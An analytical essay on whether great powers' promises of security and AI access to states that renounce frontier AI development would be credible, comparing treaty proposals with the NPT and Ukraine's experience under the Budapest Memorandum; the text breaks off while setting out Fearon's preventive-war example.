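# Credibility of Great-Power Promises to States Asked to Forgo Frontier AI Development

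## What would states give up, and what would they be promised?

Under some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence, one state would agree not to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and a more powerful state would promise it security, a supply of AI built elsewhere, or both. The model is nuclear diplomacy, in which most states have forgone nuclear weapons on roughly comparable terms. No treaty of this kind exists for AI. The proposals are academic papers and draft texts by researchers outside government, and they differ considerably over what the weaker state would give up and what, if anything, the stronger state would owe it.

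Third states matter to these schemes because a halt by the leaders alone would probably not last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted with no enforcement elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. These figures are rough and date from late 2025, but even if they are far off, a halt by the two leaders would delay development only until the next state caught up, unless that state held back too.

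### Renunciation and the kinds of promise

*Renunciation* is a state's binding commitment not to develop frontier AI nationally, whether it is closing an existing programme or giving up the option to start one. The great power that makes promises in return is the *promisor*. Diplomats distinguish a *security assurance*, which is a political promise to respect or support another state's security without a duty to defend it, from a *security guarantee*, which is a commitment to defend that state if it is attacked. Ukraine received only security assurances when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil under the 1994 Budapest Memorandum. An *access assurance* is a promise to keep supplying AI models, chips or computing services.

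A great power can promise to refrain from attack and coercion, to defend the renouncing state, or to supply it, and these promises require very different things. A promise not to attack requires no action on an ordinary day, and an invasion is easy for everyone to see, though coercion by tariff or private threat is harder to identify. A promise to defend may also require nothing for decades, then suddenly require a great deal, possibly including war with another great power. A promise to supply requires continuous action, because the great power has to license each new generation of chips, keep the service running and give the renouncing state's users access to each new model. It can also fall short gradually, by issuing a licence late or providing an older model, without ever doing anything that looks like a breach.

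Supply also affects security, because a state that depends on foreign AI for its hospitals and tax office gives its supplier a means of coercion. A promise of access is therefore worth little unless the supplier also promises not to use that access as leverage.

### The nuclear original

Most of the AI proposals borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that promotes and polices civilian nuclear energy. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to give weapons to anyone or help others make them, to share the peaceful uses of the technology, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article III also bars parties from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment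 to states outside the IAEA's safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection. Belfield (2024) models his own scheme on this rule in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The treaty contains no promise to defend anyone. Scher and colleagues repeat the general view that it kept the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without signing and North Korea did so after leaving.

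The promise to supply civilian nuclear technology is older than the NPT. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the technology in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and states founded the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT took effect. The agency's statute gives it what Belfield calls a dual mandate. It is to increase the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. Under the statute, a state that received a reactor through the agency had to keep that reactor civilian, but it did not have to renounce nuclear weapons altogether until it joined the NPT. Inspections expanded slowly. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model inspection agreement came about thirteen years after its founding.

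For AI, the comparison suggests that supply could come first, unlike the order the NPT brings to mind. Modest shipments, each with conditions, could let a state watch a promisor deliver for years before giving anything up. The comparison also suggests placing an agency between the supplier and the recipient. Belfield wants an International AI Agency with the same dual mandate, which would set and monitor safety standards and help members with skills, joint projects for public goods, and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems).

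The analogy is weakest on durability. A power reactor runs for decades, and its owner can stockpile fuel. Belfield observes that state-of-the-art AI chips are hard to stockpile because each generation goes out of date within years or even months. He counts this in favour of his scheme, since suppliers can discipline a state that breaks the rules by withholding the next generation. For the recipient, it also means that the promisor must keep supplying new chips indefinitely to fulfil the promise.

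### Certification and chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, is an early detailed scheme that would not require states to renounce frontier AI development. An International AI Organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or data centres, as meeting common standards. According to Belfield, the organisation is modelled on the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering. He points out that none of these bodies is backed by a non-proliferation regime, as the IAEA is by the NPT. A state that joined would give up the freedom to regulate as loosely as it liked in return for certification.

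Belfield's "NPT for AI" would provide that kind of backing through controls on chip exports. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that the International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. A state that came back into compliance could regain access. Only a few suppliers would need to cooperate, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have a single company, whereas each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The scheme would also build on the export controls on advanced chips that the United States introduced in October 2022.

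A compliant state would keep the right to train frontier models but give up secrecy and discretion. Its government would have to know about large training runs in advance and assess their risks, hold developers to security standards, and in time perhaps let foreign auditors into data centres. Belfield concedes that critics may attack the agreement as they attack the NPT, for drawing an unfair line between states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large chip importers, as states that could resent the arrangement. He also expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China. He replies that the export controls are here to stay, and that his scheme at least offers a way to regain access to chips. That is a fair answer to states that the controls already shut out, but a weaker one to states that buy chips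 without much trouble today and would face new conditions on their supply.

Belfield's paper also describes an arrangement that would bring America's allies closer to renunciation. A US-led public–private partnership would carry out frontier training runs and eventually absorb the remaining projects, with allies contributing money, chips, talent and energy. One model is the F-35 fighter programme, whose three tiers of partner differ in what they contribute, how much technology they receive and where they stand in the queue for aircraft. In return for their contributions, allies would get joint decision-making and a share of access and benefits, which Belfield lists among the disadvantages for Washington, though he thinks they can be mitigated.

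### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, goes much further. Every party, including the United States and China, would renounce artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, so the parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model. That limit is slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. In effect, all parties, including the states making the promises, would renounce frontier AI.

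The proposed agreement would remove the NPT's division between states that may have the restricted technology and states that may not, but control would remain unequal. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members, and both would have to agree to admit anyone else. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, anywhere in the world, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed on them, with no vote for other states, so the United States and China could later rewrite the terms that a renouncing state had accepted.

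Scher and colleagues write that benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" could encourage states to join, and that economic sanctions could follow if benefits fail. The draft articles offer less than this suggests. Sales of AI chips between parties would enjoy a "presumption of approval", which would remove a barrier but oblige nobody to sell. A technical body would still have to approve each transfer, and because every council member may veto that body's decisions, either Washington or Beijing could stop a shipment. Transfers of chip-making equipment would need the council's consensus, after an assessment of whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Parties would gain no access to AI models they did not train unless the owner granted it.

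The articles do not commit parties to defend a member that comes under attack, but they do regulate the coalition's own use of force. Where there is credible evidence that a state is pursuing superintelligence, any party could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware. Parties may use these only as a last resort, may not use them for conquest or regime change, and must stop once the threat has gone. Scher and colleagues describe the ability to make and hold chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join. It is an incentive in a sense, but an odd security assurance, because it removes a danger that the coalition itself would create.

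Parties would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement. They would also need authorisation to sell those states other advanced chips, even ones made with the 28-nanometre process of the early 2010s. The commentary raises the possibility of cutting off cloud computing and online access to models as well. A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, move its larger chip clusters to a place the council approved or make them inoperable. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving.

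A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same terms on chips and withdrawal but a different political structure. Its council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Every party has a vote in a general conference, and any party can block an amendment to the main text. France would hold a permanent seat, and Japan or Canada could win an elected one. This structure may matter more to a state deciding whether to sign than the level of the training threshold.

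### Benefit sharing as payment

Proposals to spread the gains from AI are usually called *benefit sharing*. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) cites a report on the subject, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes two different justifications for benefit sharing. One is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI development, so it is fair for everyone to share the benefits. The other treats an international agreement as a deal. The paper's example is the Nagoya Protocol on biological diversity, which can be crudely viewed as payment for genetic resources.

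If a state receives a benefit in exchange for forgoing frontier AI development, that benefit depends on the promisor still wanting the state's restraint, whereas a benefit given out of fairness does not depend on what the state has to offer.

Two proposals illustrate what states might be promised in return. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to underserved groups, and that might, "more speculatively", reduce instability by giving states a legitimate route to powerful AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes giving states that would otherwise not compete some influence over a joint project and a share of its results, but acknowledges that the need to prevent misuse may limit who can take part. Every promise of access faces a similar difficulty, because as a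 system becomes more capable, states outside the project want it more and the promisor has better safety reasons to withhold it.

| Arrangement | What a state gives up | What it gets | Who stands behind it | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force since 1970) | Nuclear weapons | Peaceful nuclear technology; negotiations on disarmament | Nuclear-weapon states and other suppliers | No nuclear exports without safeguards |
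| Certification scheme of Trager and others (2023) | Freedom to regulate AI below the common standard | Certification of its jurisdiction | An International AI Organisation | No certificate |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Unsupervised frontier training, though not frontier AI itself | Advanced chips; help through an international agency | Chip-producing states, chiefly the US and its allies | No large shipments of advanced chips until they comply |
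| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ operations and related research, for all parties | Presumed approval of chip purchases; "security", without detail | The United States and China | Presumed denial of chips; sanctions; force as a last resort |
| Companion draft (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | The same ceiling | The same chip terms, plus a vote | All parties, through a 15-member council | The same measures |

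### Different states, different sacrifices

States that sign the same agreement would give up different things. In 2024 Belfield put the amortised cost of a frontier training run at $10–100 million, and the cost of the cluster at about ten times as much. He expected runs to cost $10–100 billion within a decade if the trend continued. A *middle power*, a state with real economic or technical weight that does not lead in frontier AI, such as Japan, Canada or France, could conceivably find such sums, alone or with partners. It would be giving up an option, which has value even if never exercised because other states have to take it into account. Belfield similarly argues that the United States needs its allies' resources, including British and Canadian researchers, Dutch and East Asian chip companies, and Canadian and French electricity, which gives those allies leverage over how it treats them.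 A middle power that renounces frontier development while its resources go into another state's programme gives up some of that leverage as well as the option of its own programme.

A state that could never afford a frontier run gives up almost nothing by promising not to attempt one, but the proposed agreements may require it to give up a good deal more. Under the MIRI draft, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Such a cluster could reach the 10²² threshold for foreign approval in roughly a week, so the rules would cover a well-equipped university. The draft would also cap the retraining of existing models and ban broad areas of research. Under Belfield's scheme, a poor state with cheap electricity would lose the chance to become a "compute haven", a host for data centres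 that escape regulation elsewhere.

States asked to forgo frontier AI development have little to bargain with, so the offers they receive are modest. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition of the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, "even if some are reluctant", through its influence and its lead in AI. If exclusion from the chip trade is enough to make a state join, the coalition does not need to promise it much.

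The chip-producing states fit neither description, and Taiwan fits least of all. Its manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the NPT, under formal arrangements that would open it to inspection. Taiwan would then have the duties of a party, while China, which claims its territory, would hold one of the council's two vetoes. A promise not to attack would matter far more to Taiwan than a promise of access to chips.

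Whether other states face these choices depends first on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. The two governments reached an understanding in 2024 that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons, but it covers only their own arsenals and requires nothing of other states. The MIRI team sketches how this could change, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The two powers would begin with declarations and exchanges of information. Other states would then start to disclose their large data centres and models, and pooled resources would let them benefit from AI without the expense of fully independent programmes. Negotiations on binding limits would come only after that. As with Atoms for Peace, states would receive some of the promised benefits before they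 had to give up the right to build.

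## What did the Budapest Memorandum promise, and what does its failure show?

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear arsenal was spread across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Hoffman, in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* (2026), counts about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, then the third-largest arsenal in the world, about 1,410 in Kazakhstan, and 81 mobile missiles in Belarus. The United States insisted that only Russia should inherit the Soviet Union's status as a nuclear power. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Russia, Britain and the United States gave the same security assurances to Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had agreed to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states.

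### The six paragraphs

The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994) has six operative paragraphs. In the first five, Russia, Britain and the United States make promises to Ukraine. The sixth binds all four signatories.

| Paragraph | Promise | Older source | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and "existing borders" | Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 |
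| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows | UN Charter | Russia used force in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022 |
| 3 | Not to use economic coercion to bend Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests | Helsinki Final Act | Russia applied trade sanctions in 2013 to keep Ukraine from an agreement with the EU |
| 4 | To seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine suffers aggression, or a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used" | Standard assurances to NPT members | Britain and the United States went to the Council in 2014; Russia vetoed the resolution |
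| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it joins a nuclear state in attacking them or their allies | Standard assurances to NPT members | No signatory has used them |
| 6 | To consult if a question arises about these commitments | None | Russia stayed away from the meeting of March 2014 |

Each of the memorandum's first five paragraphs uses the verb "reaffirm". Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, traces the clauses to their sources and finds two additions, the duty to consult and the phrase "existing borders". The phrase was new because Russia had until then recognised Ukraine's borders only within the Commonwealth of Independent States, a post-Soviet grouping in which Moscow had great influence. A diplomat involved in the talks predicted that Ukraine would get "a special piece of paper which they can sell at home" (quoted in WISE,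 *NPT and East Europe*).

On the natural reading of paragraph 4, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States must seek Security Council action only if an aggressor uses or threatens to use nuclear weapons, so a conventional invasion does not trigger the duty. Many accounts suggest a broader commitment. Responsible Statecraft's *The Budapest Memo holds keys to ending the Ukraine war*, for example, describes a commitment to seek Council action after any armed attack. Even where the duty applied, Russia, as a permanent member of the Council, could veto whatever the other two proposed.

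The Budapest Memorandum does not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine, set a penalty for a breach, or name a body to decide whether a breach has occurred. Ukrainian negotiators had asked for more. Soldatenko (2025), in *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum*, quotes one of their drafts, which would have had the signatories consult on helping Ukraine remove a threat and on sanctioning the state that caused it. In *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, published by Stanford's CISAC for the thirtieth anniversary, the American negotiator Steven Pifer explains that Washington refused because it would not commit itself to using force and the Senate would probably not have ratified a guarantee. American officials did tell the Ukrainians that the United States would act if Russia broke its word, though without sending troops, but nobody discussed what the action would be.

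The memorandum's English text uses the word "assurances", while the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian texts use words that mean "guarantees". Hoffman reports that American officials read a statement into the record in January 1994 to establish that the weaker English sense applied. Soldatenko thinks the ambiguity was deliberate, because Ukraine's parliament had made its ratification of the NPT conditional on security guarantees in an "international legal document", and the nuclear powers did not want to sign anything so clearly binding. Lawyers still disagree about whether the memorandum is legally binding.

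The lack of an adjudicator mattered well before 2014. In 2007 Belarus's ambassador in Washington accused the United States of imposing sanctions in breach of its memorandum with Belarus, which has the same paragraph on economic coercion as Ukraine's. According to Charter 97 (2007), a Belarusian news site, the State Department answered that its actions were "wholly consistent with our political commitments". Belarus repeated the charge in a statement to the OSCE (2012), the European security organisation, and again nobody had the authority to rule on it. After Russia took Crimea, its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that the memorandum with Ukraine contained only one obligation, not to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum* calls this "patently and absurdly false", and the memorandum's text supports that judgement, but Ukraine had no tribunal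 in which to prove it.

### The exchange that worked and the promise that did not

The material exchanges in Ukraine's disarmament went fairly well. In the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed on "simultaneous actions". Within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Ukrainian representatives would watch the warheads being taken apart. The United States would advance Russia $60 million towards the costs and give Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. Officials valued Ukraine's share of the uranium at about $1 billion, according to Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* mentions only "minor hiccups" in carrying out the deal. The fuel supplied Ukraine with electricity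 for the next decade, according to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024).

The security promises followed a different timetable. Russia and the United States offered to give them once Ukraine joined the NPT, which it did in November 1994, and they had no end date. The last warheads had left Ukraine by 1996. After that, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold, while the other signatories still had to keep their promises of restraint indefinitely.

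For almost twenty years the main promises held, though accounts differ on whether the memorandum contributed. A former Ukrainian diplomat cited by Soldatenko says that informal consultations under paragraph 6 helped settle the 2003 dispute between Russia and Ukraine over Tuzla Island. But Brookings reports that Kyiv did not invoke the memorandum.

In 2014 the consultation clause failed. The signatories were to meet in Paris on 5 March, while Russian troops were taking over Crimea. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in Paris but did not attend. The American and British foreign ministers issued a joint statement with Ukraine. Russia then used its veto in the Security Council, and the General Assembly backed Ukraine by a large majority. None of this stopped Russia's military action in eastern Ukraine. *Budapest Memorandum at 25* (Budjeryn and Bunn, 2020) reports that the war there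 had killed 13,000 people. On 19 February 2022 President Zelensky announced that Ukraine was requesting consultations for the fourth and last time. Russia launched its full-scale invasion five days later.

### What Ukraine had to give up

Some writers reply that Ukraine lost no real deterrent, because it never controlled the weapons and launch authority stayed in Moscow. Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of Ukraine's disarmament, points out in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today, 2022) that the intercontinental missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, so they could hardly threaten anything in Russia nearer than Vladivostok. The warheads probably had a short shelf life, and most of the plants that could maintain them were in Russia. Pifer adds that Ukrainian officials looked into keeping some of the weapons and concluded that the country could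 not afford the infrastructure. If Ukraine had tried to keep them, it would have lost Western aid and international loans, and Russia might have attacked in 1994, when no Western government would have helped.

The weapons still had value to Ukraine. Budjeryn and Bunn write that the country had the scientists and industry to develop the missing parts of a weapons programme relatively quickly, and that by mid-1993 many of the rocket units on its soil, including some with custody of warheads, had sworn allegiance to Ukraine. Soldatenko quotes the historians Serhii Plokhii and Mary Sarotte, who think the lack of operational control "did not matter much in the long run" in a country with uranium deposits and missile factories. The evidence suggests that Ukraine gave up a head start towards a deterrent, rather than a working deterrent, and the bargaining power that came with it.

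In return, Ukraine also received fuel, dismantling aid, and the cancellation of energy debts it owed Russia. By compensating Ukraine, the other parties recognised that the warheads were Ukraine's to give, and Budjeryn says this recognition mattered to Kyiv as much as the goods. She rejects the popular claim that Ukraine gave up its arsenal for nothing, and still thinks that disarming was the right decision. She instead criticises what the Western signatories did with the memorandum afterwards.

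### Belarus, Kazakhstan and Libya

Russia has not attacked Belarus or Kazakhstan, but Belarus has aligned itself with Russia. Russian troops crossed Belarusian territory on their way to Kyiv in February 2022. Three days later, a referendum removed the country's nuclear-free status from its constitution, and Russian tactical nuclear weapons arrived in June 2023. Belarus's defence minister justified the deployment by saying that the guarantees in the memorandum, meaning the Western ones, had not been fulfilled.

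Kazakhstan has kept its distance from both sides. In June 2022 President Tokayev, sitting beside Vladimir Putin in St Petersburg, refused to recognise the breakaway entities of Donetsk and Luhansk. Within a day a senior member of Russia's parliament mentioned Kazakhstan's three million ethnic Russians and warned that, without friendship, "everything is possible, as in the case of Ukraine". Kazakhstan shares a 7,644-kilometre border with Russia and sends about 80 per cent of its oil exports through Russian pipelines. It has never publicly accused Russia of breaking the memorandum. In 2025 it awarded nuclear reactor contracts to both a Russian and a Chinese company.

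Hoffman argues that security assurances failed each of the three states in a different way. They did not protect Ukraine from a determined Russian attack, did not keep Belarus from hosting Russian weapons, and left Kazakhstan dependent on Russian restraint. He concludes that the United States and its allies should stop using security assurances as a nonproliferation tool, and that future disarmament deals should contain binding commitments with means of enforcement. He wants Washington to announce that it will make no such deal without either a commitment equal to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, or a timetable for joining an alliance. Hoffman admits that the Senate might refuse to ratify such commitments, that Moscow and Beijing would react sharply, and that even Article 5 is under strain.

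Hoffman's evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the assurances failed to restrain Russia when it wanted to attack Ukraine, and it gives no sign that they protected Kazakhstan. Nobody attacked Belarus, whose government chose to host Russian nuclear weapons, so its case is a failure of nonproliferation rather than a broken promise of protection. Russia has so far respected Kazakhstan's borders. Hoffman may well be right that the memorandum had no part in this, but if a country that stays intact counts as a failure, it is hard to see what would have counted as a success. The three cases are also not separate tests, since Russia is the promisor to worry about in each.

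His remedy also assumes that a guarantee is available, and in 1994 none was. Western diplomats said they could hardly give Ukraine what they had refused to Poland and Hungary, and Pifer thinks the talks would have reached an impasse if Ukraine had firmly demanded guarantees. Soldatenko is as dissatisfied with the memorandum as Hoffman is, but still finds some use in it. Russia recognised Crimea as Ukrainian without qualification, Ukraine accepted no duty of neutrality and no limit on foreign military help, and its diplomats have been able to cite a specific broken promise when asking for that help. These benefits are real, but a state should not rely on them for protection.

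Libya is a similar case outside the former Soviet Union. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and forces with Western backing killed him in 2011. Hoffman mentions the case in one sentence, as part of a pattern in which states that disarm later come to harm. The comparison is imperfect, because Libya had no finished weapon, and the intervention followed an uprising and had little to do with the earlier deal. Still, the United States and Britain, which had negotiated the renunciation, joined the air campaign eight years later, so Ukraine is not the only state to have faced force from a party to its own disarmament. Two cases remembered because they ended badly cannot show how often this happens, and it has not happened to Kazakhstan. Governments have still concluded that disarming is dangerous. Kim Jong Un declared in September 2022 that North Korea's nuclear status was irreversible.

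### Four explanations of the failure

Hoffman puts most of the blame on the design of the memorandum, above all on its lack of enforcement. The weak wording explains why Britain and the United States were free to respond as they liked, but it explains Russia's conduct much less well. The promise not to use force was clear, and the UN Charter already bound Russia to it by law, so giving the memorandum firmer legal status would have added little. Kazakhstan received the same promises and was not invaded. Rose Gottemoeller, then the American under secretary for arms control, argued in Interfax-Ukraine's *No need to change Budapest Memorandum* that the fault lay with Russia, not the document. She was defending a text her own government had signed, but her point is sound. The wording was weak partly because Washington did not intend to fight, and stronger wording would have helped only if it had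 changed that intention.

The cases better fit the idea that the promisor was itself the threat. Russia was the one state likely to attack Ukraine, and people knew this at the time. Its parliament claimed the Crimean port of Sevastopol in 1993, during the talks. Leonid Kravchuk, who had signed the Trilateral Statement as Ukraine's president, told reporters the following year that if Russia went into Crimea "no one will even raise an eyebrow", as The Moscow Times' *Kiev Scorns NPT Exchange Deal* reported. The memorandum relied on the likely attacker's promise not to attack, and that attacker could also boycott the consultations and veto any action by the Security Council. Kazakhstan depends on the same neighbour. Libya fits too, though its relations with Western governments had been improving for years before the uprising. This explanation doesn't account for the timing. Russia was already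 a potential threat in 1994 but did not invade for nearly twenty years, so its aims, its strength or the response it expected must have changed.

The other signatories' lack of will may have affected that expectation. Budjeryn says the United States and Britain gave the memorandum very little emphasis after the joint statement of March 2014. The Obama administration left the peace talks to France and Germany. Washington imposed economic sanctions on Russia and later sent weapons, but it did not present the military aid as fulfilling a promise made in 1994. After the full-scale invasion, the United States provided well over $100 billion in military and financial assistance in about three years, which Pifer regards as consistent with what American officials had said during the memorandum's negotiation. This response was many times larger than the one in 2014, though the memorandum's text was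 the same. The scale of the attack and American views of what was at stake seem to have determined the response far more than the text did. The cases of Kazakhstan and Belarus are less informative, since neither has asked the Western signatories for protection against Russia.

The effect of Ukraine's loss of leverage is harder to assess, because it depends on what would have happened if Ukraine had kept the warheads. When the Russian parliament claimed Sevastopol in 1993, Ukrainian negotiators could respond by hardening their position on disarmament. In 2014 they had no comparable response. The loss of leverage cannot by itself have caused the attack, since Kazakhstan had disarmed just as fully and Russia did not invade it, but it made Ukraine easier to attack once Russia wanted to. The best evidence that leverage mattered is that Russia kept its promise to deliver fuel, which it carried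 out while Ukraine still had warheads to send, and broke its promise of restraint, which extended long after the last warhead had gone. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the fuel cost Russia little, given American funding, while leaving Ukraine alone meant giving up an ambition.

These explanations work best together. Russia had the motive, Ukraine had little to bargain with, and Western powers had declined in advance to fight.

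### What carries over to AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make the broadest objection to drawing any lesson from the memorandum's failure. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, they argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways, each of which undermines the bargain on which the NPT rests.

AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is as a weapon. AI is not a weapon, and most of its uses will be commercial or in military tasks such as logistics and decision support. A state that gives up nuclear weapons can carry on with nearly everything else it does, whereas limits on AI may affect any part of its economy.

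AI is also less *excludable*, meaning that suppliers find it harder to keep it from others. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and a group of exporters can control who gets them. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. A few companies make most of them, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia's best chips into China. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese firms to catch up in time, especially since export controls give them more reason to find substitutes. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and anyone who has a trained model can copy it. If free models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most business and military purposes, controlling the frontier would give a cartel little power to deny others useful AI.

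Finally, Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of AI is continuous. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, but with AI, as with electricity or the combustion engine, performance matters more than possession, so there is no obvious line for a state to promise not to cross. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for technologies that everybody has.

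This is a serious objection to the proposals themselves. If nobody can keep frontier AI from spreading, an agreement to forgo it could fail before anyone had to honour a promise made in return. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, only partly defends the comparison. He thinks a treaty could attach a stigma to dangerous kinds of AI, as the NPT did to nuclear weapons, and that governments could track chips somewhat as they track uranium. But he accepts that AI is easier to replicate than nuclear weapons, and that states would struggle to agree on which of its many dangers to ban.

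But the objection is about controlling a technology, and Russia did not invade Ukraine because of any property specific to uranium. More of Ukraine's experience applies to the separate question of how a powerful state treats a weaker one after making promises to it.

Weak wording would also be a problem in an AI agreement, and probably a worse one. Sending troops into Crimea breached the Budapest Memorandum on any reading except Lavrov's. If the value of AI is continuous, a promise of access has to specify how recent a model, how much compute and at what price, and the state making the promise could default gradually on each of these terms. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves "security" undefined, which makes it less precise than the Budapest Memorandum.

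Whatever the technology, the state making the promise may itself be the threat. The same draft gives the United States and China vetoes, which would put them in the position Russia held in 2014. AI adds to the danger because it is so general that its supplier could do damage in many more places than a supplier of reactor fuel could. The comparison with Ukraine fits some renouncing states better than others. Taiwan, facing China, is in something like Ukraine's position. Canada or Japan would mostly be relying on an ally, whose more likely failings are neglect and commercial pressure.

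If the promise is to help a state under attack, a lack of will among the other signatories would matter as much for AI as it did in 2014. Horowitz and Kahn's argument is somewhat reassuring about promises to supply models and chips. If capable models and chips become available from many sources, a state cut off by one promisor can turn to another supplier, so it depends less on the other signatories' loyalty.

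The differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter most for leverage. Ukraine could bargain because even a few warheads alarmed Washington, and it lost that power when the warheads left the country. A middle power whose AI programme trails the leaders would start with much less to trade. It would also lose less on signing, since it would keep its engineers and older models, though how far these would let it start again is uncertain. Horowitz and Kahn see one case in which AI would have the all-or-nothing value of a nuclear weapon, which is if a breakthrough to superintelligence gave its creator a lasting advantage. They consider this idea ambiguous and unproven, but Scher and colleagues base their case for renouncing frontier AI on it. If the idea is right, a state that had renounced frontier AI could end up with as little leverage as Ukraine had after 1996. If it is wrong, the great powers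 have much less reason to ask for renunciation.

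## Why would a great power stop keeping its promise?

Russia promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders, and did so for almost twenty years before seizing Crimea. A promise can fail in this way even if everyone who signed it was sincere. Political scientists say that two states face a *commitment problem* when both prefer an agreement to the alternatives, but one will later gain by breaking it and no court or police force can stop it. If the other state foresees this, it may refuse to sign. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others expect a state to keep, either because it will still have reason to keep it or because it will be unable to break it.

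### How a good bargain fails

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders would fail to reach one. One reason is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. Another is that states may be unable to commit to keeping a settlement, even if they know everything about each other. Fearon illustrates this second problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because a gunslinger who is killed cannot retaliate later.

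Preventive war follows a similar logic. In Fearon's model, two states divide something of value every year while one of them grows stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that what they divide is worth 1 a year and that both states value each year at 0.9 of the year before, so the whole stream is worth 10. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. The rising state has a 50 per cent chance of winning today and will have an 80 per cent chance from next year. War would cost the declining state 1.

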